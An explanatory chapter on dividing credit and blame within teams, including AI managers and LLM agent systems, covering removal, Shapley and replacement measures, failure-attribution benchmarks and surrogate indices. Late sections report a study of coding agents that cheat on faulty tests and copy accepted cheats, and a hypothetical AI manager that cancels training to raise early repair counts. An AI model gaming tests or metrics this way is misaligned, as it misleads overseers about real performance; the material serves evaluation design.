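A paired run measures how much a team's result changes with its manager. A firm that wants to divide a bonus, or find out who caused a failure, also needs a way to divide one result among everyone who produced it. In the example below, different methods of doing this credit the same manager with 10, 4 and 3. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

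### Why a joint result has no natural division

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) describes two people lifting heavy cargo into trucks. You can't tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much each contributed, because they lifted every load together. Economists call this team production, meaning that the output is not a sum of separate individual outputs. Alchian and Demsetz thought this was why firms have managers. In their view, somebody has to watch what each person does, and will watch carefully only if they keep whatever is left after paying the others.

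Suppose a manager and two workers could produce the following amounts:

| Who is working | Output |
|---|---|
| One worker | 10 |
| Both workers | 20 |
| Manager alone | 0 |
| Manager and one worker | 12 |
| Manager and both workers | 30 |
| A typical manager and both workers | 27 |

Without the manager, credit is easy to divide, since each worker makes 10 whether or not the other is there. With the manager, the team makes 30. The workers' separate output accounts for 20 of that. The manager adds 2 when paired with either worker, for another 4, and the last 6 appear only when all three work together. The economist John Harsanyi proposed this kind of breakdown, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on it to divide credit among language-model agents. But the breakdown doesn't settle who should get the 6, because the team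 would lose all of it if any one of the three were absent.

The same difficulty affects pay. Suppose two technicians share their takings equally, and nobody can observe how hard either works. An extra hour from one of them would bring in $100, and that technician would need at least $60 to make the effort worthwhile. The hour is worth working, but the technician would receive only $50 for it and so doesn't work it. For both to work the right amount, each would have to gain the full $100 from their own extra hour, and the team can't pay out $200 for every $100 it earns.

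Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem is general. No rule for sharing exactly what the team produces can give every member the right incentive, and Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. An outsider who keeps some of the money can solve the problem. If full effort costs each technician $300 and brings in $1,000 altogether, an owner can pay each $400 when takings reach $1,000 and nothing otherwise. Neither will slack, because that would save at most $300 of effort and lose $400 of pay. But the owner makes the most money when the team narrowly misses the target, so the technicians have some reason to distrust the arrangement.

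### Credit by removal

The removal measure credits each member with the team's result minus what the result would be without that member. The manager gets 30 − 20 = 10, and each of the two workers gets 30 − 12 = 18. These credits add up to 46, although the team made only 30, which is the same double counting as with Northgate's telephone diagnosis.

AI researchers use the same idea, under the name "difference reward", to train groups of agents. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define one version roughly as

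difference reward = team result − team result if this agent had taken a fixed default action

If the default is to do nothing, the second term is roughly the result in a world where the agent "had never existed" (*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, 2011). This term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so an agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's result. Subtracting it also removes much of the noise that other agents create. When Tumer and Wolpert had 100 agents select a combination of faulty devices, the agents had difficulty learning if they were all rewarded with the overall result.

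The credits add up to 46, so Holmstrom's problem arises if somebody has to pay them out of 30. The total doesn't matter if the credits are used only as rewards in training, because nobody has to pay those.

The default action can be hard to choose. What is the default for a manager who has to give an urgent repair to somebody? Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid the choice in a method called COMA, which compares each action with the average of everything the agent might have done:

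credit for an action = Q(all actions taken) − Σ π(a) × Q(a, other agents' actions unchanged)

Here Q is the team's expected future reward, which a separate model estimates during training, and π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a. Suppose a manager gives urgent repairs to a senior technician 75% of the time, with an expected team result of 30, and to a junior one 25% of the time, with an expected result of 22. The weighted average is 28, so choosing the senior technician gets a credit of 2 and choosing the junior one gets a credit of −6.

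These credits average zero over the manager's own choices (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6), as they would for a much better or much worse manager. COMA is therefore useful for finding which decisions a manager should make more often, but it can't show whether the manager is worth having.

Both methods hold the other agents' actions fixed, but in real teams those actions change when the manager is removed. The figure of 20 in the example assumes that the two workers organise themselves. If an evaluator deletes the manager's messages from a log and leaves the workers waiting for instructions, the result may be close to zero, and the manager will seem to deserve nearly all the credit. To measure the effect of removing the manager properly, the evaluator has to run the team again without the manager and let the workers adapt.

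### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides a shared result into credits that add up exactly to the total. Each member's credit is the average increase in output when they join the team, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

In a third of the orders, the manager joins first and adds nothing. In another third, it joins after one worker and raises output from 10 to 12. In the rest, it joins last and raises output from 20 to 30. The manager's credit is the average of 0, 2 and 10, which is 4, and the same calculation gives each worker 13. This is equivalent to dividing each joint gain equally among those who took part in it. The manager gets half of the gain of 2 it makes with each worker, and a third of the further gain of 6 made only when all three work together.

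The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, members who contribute identically get the same credit, a member who never adds anything gets none, and credits for two separate results can be added together. These are reasonable conditions for a bonus pool. But the calculation gives weight to teams that no firm would set up. The manager's credit is low partly because, in a third of the orders in which members could join, the manager comes first and has nobody to manage.

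The Shapley value is also a poor guide to whether the team should have a manager. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes subtracting each agent's running cost before dividing the credit, so that an expensive agent doesn't get full credit for good work. If the manager costs 5 to run, its Shapley credit falls from 4 to −1. Yet removing it would leave the firm 5 worse off, because the firm would lose 10 and save only 5.

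The number of possible teams grows quickly as members are added. A manager and Northgate's eight technicians could form 511 teams, and each would need enough runs to average out chance. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) uses only three agents, which makes the full calculation manageable. For larger systems, evaluators can sample some of the orders or use a shortcut.

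*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planning agent and its workers together. The paper describes SHARP's credits as approximate Shapley values, but SHARP calculates a worker's credit by masking that worker's part of a run and measuring how far the reward falls. This is the removal method, which would give each worker in the example 18 instead of 13.

According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, SHARP improved results by an average of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. The survey also covers a method in which a language model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent's contribution. Researchers can't check such credits against a correct answer because they can't observe the true division. Better results after training show that the credits were useful for training, but a firm shouldn't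 treat the credits as a fair basis for bonuses.

### Replacement by a typical manager

The replacement measure is the manager effect with a typical manager as the alternative. It subtracts what the team would achieve under a typical manager from its actual result, which here gives 30 − 27 = 3.

| Measure | Manager | Each worker | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 10 | 18 | 46 | Should this team have a manager? |
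| Shapley value | 4 | 13 | 30 | How should the team divide a fixed bonus? |
| Replacement | 3 | Needs results for a typical worker | – | Should the firm keep this manager or find another? |

A firm can lose money by using the wrong measure. Suppose this manager costs 4 more than a typical one. The removal credit of 10 makes the extra cost look worthwhile, but the firm would be better off by 1 if it switched to the typical one. Replacement is the most relevant measure for most firms buying an AI manager.

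All three numbers also depend on who else is in the team. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, built a software team from five language-model agents with different roles, then gave one role at a time to a weaker model. A weak engineer made the project fail, while a weak project manager did less damage. When several members were weak, the team's performance was close to the product of the separate effects. For example, if one weak member would cut output to 80% and another would cut it to 50%, both together would cut it to 40%, a loss of 60 percentage points, although the separate losses add up to 70.

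If managers' effects multiply in this way, the same manager adds more to a stronger team's results. The weak project manager did little harm here, but that may not hold elsewhere, since it mainly scheduled work within a fixed procedure.

### When the manager has changed the workers

Evaluators often adjust for workers' skill so that a manager doesn't get credit for inheriting a good team. But a manager who hires, trains or dismisses people is partly responsible for the team's current skill, so adjusting for it removes part of the manager's effect. Statisticians call such a variable a bad control. The age of the staff in the Italian offices is another example.

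Suppose a depot's monthly repairs equal 150, plus 10 for each point of the technicians' average skill, plus whatever the manager adds directly. Northgate's technicians start with an average skill of 5, so the depot does 200 repairs under a manager who adds nothing. A new manager trains them to an average of 6 and adds 4 repairs through better scheduling, so the total rises to 214 and the new manager's true effect is 14. A second depot does 220 repairs because its technicians have had an average skill of 7 throughout. It keeps the same manager, who adds nothing.

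| Adjustment | Northgate's 214 is compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220, the second depot's output | −6 |
| Current skill | 210, the expected output at a skill of 6 | +4 |
| Skill before the new manager arrived | 200, the expected output at a skill of 5 | +14 |

Only the adjustment for starting skill gives the right answer, and that adjustment depends on when starting skill is measured. If the evaluator measures it again every January, skill gained through training in the first year counts as starting skill in the second.

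An evaluator might want only the effect of scheduling, the 4. But in real data, adjusting for current skill may not recover even that. If a depot reached a skill of 6 without any training from its manager, its technicians were probably unusually keen, and keen technicians may also work faster. Comparing Northgate with such a depot would make the new manager's scheduling look worse than it is.

Some later changes do call for an adjustment, such as a transfer that head office orders without consulting the manager. When a manager hires the whole team, as Luna did, there is no starting skill to measure. The evaluator can instead adjust for conditions before the first hire, such as local wages and the number of job seekers.

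Managers change their teams partly by influencing whether people stay. In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2021) used survey answers to measure how well managers at a large high-tech firm dealt with the people under them. Employees were much less likely to leave managers who scored well.

Part of that pattern could arise because contented employees both praise their managers and stay. Hoffman and Tadelis therefore also looked at new employees, who had no part in their manager's earlier scores, and at employees who switched managers. These comparisons supported the view that the managers caused the difference. The same managers did not consistently improve most of the other observed employee outcomes, so an evaluation that left out departures could have missed most of what they did well.

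At Northgate, each technician does about 25 repairs a month. If a replacement works at half speed for the first six months, each departure loses about 75 repairs. A manager who prevents one departure a year therefore adds about six repairs a month, more than the gain from a manager one standard deviation above average in the earlier calculation. An evaluator who adjusts for the technicians' current experience would give the manager no credit for this.

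AI workers don't resign, but an AI manager may rewrite their instructions, add to their memories or choose which models to use. In a paired run, the effects of those changes should count as part of the manager's result.

### The overseer's share

The same measures can divide credit between an AI manager and its overseer. In the formal model that Masters and colleagues propose, the person who sets the goals can be treated as an agent with their own observations, aims and actions, and those actions may include everything the manager can do. A passive person can instead be treated as part of the team's circumstances. This simpler treatment is reasonable only if the person doesn't intervene, because otherwise the overseer's work will look like the manager's.

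Suppose the same two workers produce these amounts:

| | No AI manager | AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 20 | 18 |
| Usual overseer | 25 | 30 |

A firm that only compares its result before the change (20) with its result after (30) will credit the AI with the whole gain of 10. But the overseer would have achieved 25 without the AI, so removing the AI would lower the result by only 5. Removing the overseer would lower it by 12, to 18, because this AI does slightly worse unsupervised than the workers do with no manager. Dividing the gain of 10 by Shapley value gives the AI 1.5 and the overseer 8.5. If the same overseer has to cover twenty depots, the result at each may fall from 30 towards 18.

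Ordinary operation gives the result with both the manager and the overseer in place, which is the only result the record of Andon Market provides. The log needs to include every intervention and the overseer's hours.

If the workers are also AIs, an evaluator can measure the AI manager alone by running the task twice, once with the overseer's messages and once with them blocked. The blocked run needs a rule for unanswered requests, or the manager may spend it waiting for approval. Deleting the overseer's corrections from an old log won't work, because what happened afterwards depended on them.

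With human workers, the firm can withhold some of the overseer's corrections at random. Suppose an overseer wants to change 200 rotas, and the software applies the changes to only half of them. If 4 of the corrected rotas leave a shift unfilled and 13 of the uncorrected ones do, the corrections prevent about nine unfilled shifts per hundred rotas. Withholding corrections is acceptable only for small, reversible mistakes, and not for dismissals. The comparison doesn't show how the AI would perform after months without supervision, when uncorrected mistakes could build on one another.

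To measure the overseer alone, the firm has to switch the AI off and have the same person manage the team. It also has to decide how much time that person gets. If the overseer spends two hours a week supervising the AI, two hours of management without the AI is the right comparison for dividing credit. If the firm would replace the AI with a full-time manager, it should test full-time management. Records from before the AI arrived can help only if the same person was in charge and little else has changed.

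### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of AI agents fails, developers want to know which agent to fix. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails.

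The agent at fault can differ between the two definitions. Suppose a manager passes on a wrong figure at step 3, and a reviewer who could have caught it at step 9 doesn't. Correcting step 3 would have saved the task, so the manager made the decisive error under the first definition. But the task could still have succeeded until the reviewer missed the mistake, so the reviewer is at fault under the second.

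*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, built from the logs of 127 systems. Methods have improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces how possible errors spread. In one failed task, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooked an entry in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly attributed the failure to the second agent.

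Other results are less encouraging. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge on the hand-built systems in Who&When, and *ReCast* (2026) trained a method that ranks the steps of a run by how likely each is to have caused the failure.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
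| GPT-4o in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | Who&When, hand-built systems | 59.8% | 6.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text tasks | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| *ReCast* | TraceElephant, two subsets | – | 35.7% and 27.0% |
| *ReCast* | AFTraj-2K | – | 84.1% |

These figures depend at least as much on the test as on the method. Who&When Pro contains errors that researchers inserted, which are probably easier to find than natural ones. When the same underlying model was shown the whole log and asked to name the decisive step, it was right 69.7% of the time on Who&When Pro and 17.9% of the time on Who&When.

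A method may score well on failure attribution without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures in some sets of customer-service tasks. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the labels by convention put the error at the step where it did so. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. Managers often fail by omission too, for example by never checking a worker's output, and then there may be no single step to blame.

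Many failures have more than one cause. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 failures from the Who&When dataset and found the dataset's official answer about the cause uncertain in 14. In five of these, a coordinating agent and its worker were both at fault. In one, the coordinator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

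Ma and colleagues test whether a suspected instruction or plan is to blame for a failure by changing it and rerunning the task from that point. This turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes on two sets of tasks, and 49% on a third. A successful repair is much better evidence than a judge's reading of the log, but it shows only that a better instruction would have been enough, and a better worker might have succeeded with the original one. Some failed tasks also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so evaluators should also rerun failed tasks without changing anything.

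Counting how often each manager gets the blame can also mislead a firm, because the mistakes may not be spread evenly. Suppose the manager is at fault in 20% of failures, and the method identifies the right agent 72% of the time. If half of its mistakes about workers' failures fall on the manager, who appears throughout the log, the manager will be blamed for about 26% of failures, and roughly 44% of those accusations will be false. Before using such counts to compare managers, the firm should check a random sample of the accusations by rerunning the tasks.

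## How can a manager be judged before the results arrive?

Every method so far needs a result to analyse, but some results of a manager's decisions arrive years later, when the workers have moved on and the company has already decided whether to keep the manager. The evaluator can wait for the late result or use an early measure that predicts it, which statisticians call a surrogate. Surrogates have worked well in some tests, but they are most likely to fail when a new kind of manager gets good early results in a new way.

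### How late the effects can be

*Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025) followed office workers at a multinational consumer goods company from 2011 to 2021. The company rotates managers between teams about every two years. Minni called managers "high-flyers" if they had become managers by the age of 30, as about a quarter had. She compared workers whose ordinary manager was replaced by a high-flyer with workers whose ordinary manager was replaced by another ordinary manager. Both groups changed managers, so any disruption from the change itself cancels out.

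The high-flyers' workers moved sideways into different jobs more often, for example from customer service to logistics. The difference became clear after about five quarters and kept growing for five years. Promotions to manager did not detectably increase for three years. Seven years after the change, the workers had made 40% more sideways moves and earned 13% more. The moves could account for about 64% of the extra pay, so the good managers had probably noticed what people were suited to.

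An evaluator who judged a high-flyer at the end of those two years would have missed nearly all of this. They might even have marked the manager down, because many of the workers moved to other teams, which got the benefit.

The size of the pay gain is less certain than its direction. Minni (2024) estimated the gain at 30% in an earlier draft of the paper. Pay is also an imperfect measure of output, although salespeople who had gained a high-flyer manager sold more three years later (p = 0.052).

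Teachers' effects can take even longer to appear. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school records to tax records for about a million children. One year with a teacher who was one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and earnings at age 28 by 1.3%. The children were about 12 on average when they had these teachers, so the effect on earnings could not be measured until about 16 years later.

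The pupils' advantage in test scores faded rapidly in later grades, yet their gain in earnings was about what the scores from the teacher's own year would have predicted. Waiting longer therefore doesn't always give a better surrogate. Someone who retested the pupils a few years later would have underestimated the teacher more than someone who used the first result.

The earnings estimate relies on adjusting for differences between pupils, so it is open to doubts about sorting like Rothstein's. For college attendance, Chetty and colleagues could also use changes in a school's teaching staff, and they got almost the same estimate, 0.86 points.

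### From one surrogate to an index

Cancer researchers often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours because they can't wait to see how long patients live. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test for such substitutes. If S is the early measure and Y the final result, then

distribution of Y given S and the treatment = distribution of Y given S

An early measure can stand in for the final result only if, once you know the early measure, also knowing which treatment somebody received doesn't help you predict the final result. For managers, this means that two depots with the same early figures, one under an AI manager and one under a person, should on average do equally well later. It isn't enough for the early measure to predict the final result well among depots with human managers.

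A single measure rarely passes this test, because a manager can affect the future in several ways. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measures into one prediction:

1. Use past records that contain both S and Y to estimate h(S) = E[Y|S], the average final result of teams with those early measures.
2. Run a trial for long enough to observe S under each manager.
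3. Calculate h(S) for every team in the trial and compare the averages.

predicted effect = average h(S) under the new manager − average h(S) under the old one

The past records don't have to include the new manager, which makes the method attractive for anything recently invented. In return, it needs three assumptions:

- **No confounding in the trial.** Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** S meets Prentice's criterion. The manager has no effect on Y that bypasses S, and no unrecorded factor influences both S and Y.
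- **Comparability.** Teams with the same S have the same average Y in the records as in the trial, and the records include teams with early measures like those in the trial.

The data that the method uses can't show whether these assumptions hold, so Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the answer was already known. In the late 1980s, researchers had randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to a programme that urged them to take any job they could find. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues learned h(S) from 13,725 people in three other places, using their early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They then used h(S) to predict the nine-year effect in Riverside from only the early results there.

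| Quarters of early results | Effect on employment so far | Prediction from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then declined, so anyone who assumed that the early gain would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by nearly a factor of two. The index estimated that effect almost exactly from six quarters of data, seven and a half years before the full results were available.

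This result is impressive, but Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the true effect. An evaluator who stopped after two quarters would have predicted about half of it. They also used the results they had set aside to test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed but comparability failed. The violation was about one percentage point, too small to spoil the prediction, but nobody could have known that in advance. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

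### A prediction with the wrong sign

Suppose the lift company randomly assigns an AI manager to some depots and leaves human managers in charge of the others. After three months, it knows how many repairs each depot has done and how many technicians have quit. Its records from years of human management give the formula

predicted monthly repairs at the end of the year = 40 + 0.8 × early monthly repairs − 5 × early quits

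| Average per depot | Human manager | AI manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly repairs in the first three months | 200 | 215 | +15 |
| Technicians who quit in the first three months | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Predicted monthly repairs at the end of the year | 197.5 | 207 | +9.5 |
| Actual monthly repairs at the end of the year | 197.5 | 187 | −10.5 |

The AI manager has raised both output and quits, and the extra output outweighs the extra quits on the index. But it got many of the extra repairs by cancelling each technician's eight hours of monthly training. By the end of the year, each depot loses 20 repairs a month because technicians who missed the training can't fix the newer lifts. The real effect is 9.5 − 20, or −10.5.

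Random assignment can't prevent this mistake, because the formula is wrong for the AI manager. Human managers all gave about the same amount of training, so the formula's constant includes the benefit of that training, even when the formula is applied to AI depots that had none. Adding training hours to the index wouldn't fix this if the human managers always gave between six and ten hours, because the company would have no records of what happens to a depot that gives none.

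*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an early gain can be followed by a later loss, called the "surrogate paradox", even when the whole effect passes through the early measures. This can happen when an unrecorded factor affects both early and late results. For instance, depots with good roads do more repairs in both March and December, so part of the 0.8 in the formula reflects roads. If an extra early repair leads to only 0.1 extra repairs later, the formula should predict 0.1 × 15 − 5 × 0.5, a loss of one repair a month. Including each depot's pre-trial output would remove much of this error.

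The company's own habits can have a similar effect. If head office used to buy new vans for depots that started the year well, the 0.8 also includes the effect of the vans. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that an index learned from such records tends to exaggerate the effect of a new treatment. But when Bernard, Lee and Wang compared surrogate predictions with the actual results of nine long trials in development economics, the predictions tended to be too low (*Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects without Long-Term Outcome Data*, 2023).

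### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that specialists from 15 platforms agreed at a workshop that effects often grow or shrink over time but rarely change sign. The specialists also agreed that it is often hard to find a better surrogate for a long-term result than the same measure taken early, such as this week's visits for visits in six months.

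The exceptions are relevant to managers. Facebook removed some of its filters against low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time fell for three weeks but was higher than in the comparison group after three months. In both cases, lower quality increased activity only temporarily. A manager who postpones inspections or cancels training also improves early results and harms later ones, so reversals may be more common in management than on platforms.

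The rate at which early and late decisions agree can also make the early decisions look better than they are, especially when few changes deserve approval. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% also passed on the actual two-month results, and the index would have approved 65% of all the changes that passed. If 10 changes in 100 deserved approval, the index would approve about eight, including six or seven of the right ones. It would agree with the later decision on about 95 changes, compared with 90 for a rule that rejected everything.

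### The same numbers reached by other means

An index learned from human managers may fail for an AI manager even if every calculation is correct. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses clicks to predict sales. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were interested in the product and often bought it, but a misleading advertisement could get just as many clicks without selling anything.

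Minni found that high-flyers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings with their workers. This could be a useful early sign for human managers, since they have little time and are unlikely to waste it. But an AI manager can message every technician all day with almost no effort, so an index that included meeting time would predict very successful careers for technicians even if the messages were mostly interrupting them.

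Quits may also mean something different under an AI manager. Technicians who leave a human manager have often fallen out with that person, which suggests that more will follow. Those who leave in an AI manager's first month may just dislike the idea of one, and those who stay may be content. The formula's penalty of five repairs per quit could therefore be too high, or it could be too low if the first to leave are experienced technicians who can easily find another job.

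According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index generally works only for changes of the same kind as those it was learned from, so an index built on experiments with notifications can be badly wrong about a change in how a site ranks its content. Replacing a person with software is probably a different kind of change from replacing one person with another. To learn a new index, a firm would need long-run experiments with AI managers, at least as many as the index has components, and few firms will have that many soon. Until then, an index learned from people is better for choosing which AI managers to test for longer than for deciding which to keep.

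### Which early measures have support

Output in the first few months is the early measure with the strongest general support, because it is usually an early part of the result the firm cares about. Estimates based on it can still be far off in size, as in Riverside, and judging managers by it rewards them for neglecting the future.

Counting rework, such as repeat repairs to lifts that break down again within a month, helps to correct this. The evidence that it helps is indirect and comes mainly from the platforms, which found that activity is most misleading when quality has changed. Rework takes time to appear, so a three-month figure should leave out repairs from the last few weeks.

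The evidence on quits is mixed. Hoffman and Tadelis found fewer departures under better managers, as did Lazear and colleagues. But the high-flyer managers in Minni's study had no detectable effect on quits or layoffs, even though their workers did much better in the long run. A jump in quits is worth investigating, but a normal rate is little evidence of whether a manager is good.

Minni's high-flyers also got better anonymous ratings from their workers, so ratings seem to be somewhat informative about human managers. Ratings of AI managers, such as the one at Andon Market, may partly reflect workers' feelings about software or a preference for a lenient boss. Answers to questions about specific events, such as "Did you know what to do this morning?", are probably less affected by these attitudes than a general score.

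Both long-run studies give good support for using skill growth as an early measure, since pupils' test scores predicted their earnings and workers who moved to more suitable jobs later earned more. A lift company could test each technician on unfamiliar faults at the start of the trial and again after three months. In the example, this would probably have exposed the missing training. The company should also credit the manager when technicians move to better jobs elsewhere in the company, rather than counting those moves only as losses to the depot.

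### Following some teams to the end

The only way to check whether an early measure works for AI managers is to compare its predictions with final results. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without some long experiments. Even a few help, because checking an existing formula takes much less data than learning a new one.

The lift company could randomly choose ten AI depots and ten human ones before the trial starts, and keep their managers in place for the full year whatever the early results. Choosing them in advance matters because companies tend to stop experiments that look very good or very bad, so the ones that happen to run for a year are a biased sample with few failures.

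At the end of the year, the company subtracts each depot's prediction from its actual result. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 12 repairs within each group. The difference between the two groups' average errors then has a standard error of 12 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 5. In the example, the AI depots fall short of their predictions by 20 repairs on average, while the human depots match theirs on average. A gap this large would hardly ever arise by chance. The company can subtract it from the index's prediction for all its depots, which gives the correct figure of 9.5 − 20 = −10.5. Twenty depots would be too few to detect a gap of five repairs, which could still cancel a modest gain.

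The company should also track how technicians do after they leave. If the AI manager's best people transfer to other depots and do well there, a comparison of depots won't show this.

### When the measure becomes the target

A surrogate that works while nobody is trying to raise it may stop working once managers' jobs depend on it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed one reason in 1991. Suppose a manager divides the week between scheduling repairs, which the company can count, and training, which it can't. An hour of scheduling is worth $100 to the company and an hour of training is worth $200. On a flat salary, the manager has no reason to neglect either. The company then offers a $1 bonus for each extra hour's worth of repairs. If both tasks are equally tiring, the manager will move every training hour to scheduling. Moving ten hours earns the manager $10 and costs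 the company $1,000.

The count of repairs may already be perfectly accurate, so measuring them better wouldn't help. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the company may do best to pay no bonus, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

Although an AI manager doesn't want a bonus, developers can cause the same neglect by training it on the measure, and firms can cause it by using the measure to choose among versions. Suppose a firm tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the most repairs after three months. Eight sets are equally good, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 repairs. The other two lead the AI to cancel staff training, which adds 15 repairs at first. The best result among the eight will be about 7 repairs above their average, so the firm will almost certainly keep one of the two harmful sets, although nobody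 asked for less staff training.

Schools have long had this problem when judging teachers by test scores. Teachers can raise scores by drilling pupils on the test, and some have cheated. In 2003, economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing the lowest-scoring 5% of teachers after three years would be worth about $185,000 per classroom in pupils' later earnings. They add that test scores are useful for judging teachers only if the scores still predict later success once schools use them for that purpose.

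AI workers can game a measure too, and they can learn to do it from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that happens to share its name with the shop manager.

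| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But Vaid also isolated the effect of stating the target. Of 68 agents working alone who read a sentence on how work gets accepted, 30 cheated, although no teammate had set an example. Of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 cheated.

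This is a serious problem for anyone who scores managers by how much work their teams complete. Suppose two managers each give 100 such agents a problem with a faulty test. The first accepts anything that passes, and once it has accepted one cheat, about 94 of its agents finish. The second accepts only honest work, so none of its agents finish. An early count of completed work would rank the worse manager far higher. Vaid's problems were all impossible to solve honestly, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary work, where only some tests are faulty.

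The result also depends on the workers. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. A manager with careless acceptance rules could therefore get good results with one worker model and bad results with another.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A lift company could similarly send technicians from other depots to reinspect a random tenth of repaired lifts, without telling the manager which. These checks also need to be quick, because agents are more likely to copy a cheat once it has been accepted. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so correcting the record later helps, but much less than rejecting the cheat at the start.

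Cheating could also distort results after the manager has changed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 7 percentage points (39% and 32%). Starting new conversations may therefore be an easy precaution, at least when the notes don't contain the cheat.

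### Verdicts on retired models

By the time the final results arrive, a firm may no longer be able to use the manager that produced them. The pay gains Minni found took seven years, whereas Andon Market had changed Luna's configuration within eight months of opening. Suppliers withdraw old models, and their customers usually want the new ones anyway.

If the AI manager changes during a long trial, the final result reflects the whole sequence of versions. Sigerson and colleagues suggest writing the result as Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_t), where Z₁ is the version in the first period, Z₂ the version in the second, and so on. The trial can show what it was like to have this supplier's managers for a year, which may be what a buyer wants to know, but not what the latest version would have done from the start.

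The more versions differ, the less a trial of an old version reveals about its successor. Suppose a trial puts the old version's effect at +10 repairs a month, with a standard error of 3, and each new version's effect differs from the last one's by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 5. If the supplier has released three versions since, the uncertainty about the current one is √(3² + 3 × 5²), or about 9. A three-month index with an error of 6 would then be a better guide to the current manager's effect than a year of excellent data on the old version. If the two errors are independent, combining the estimates reduces the uncertainty to about 5.

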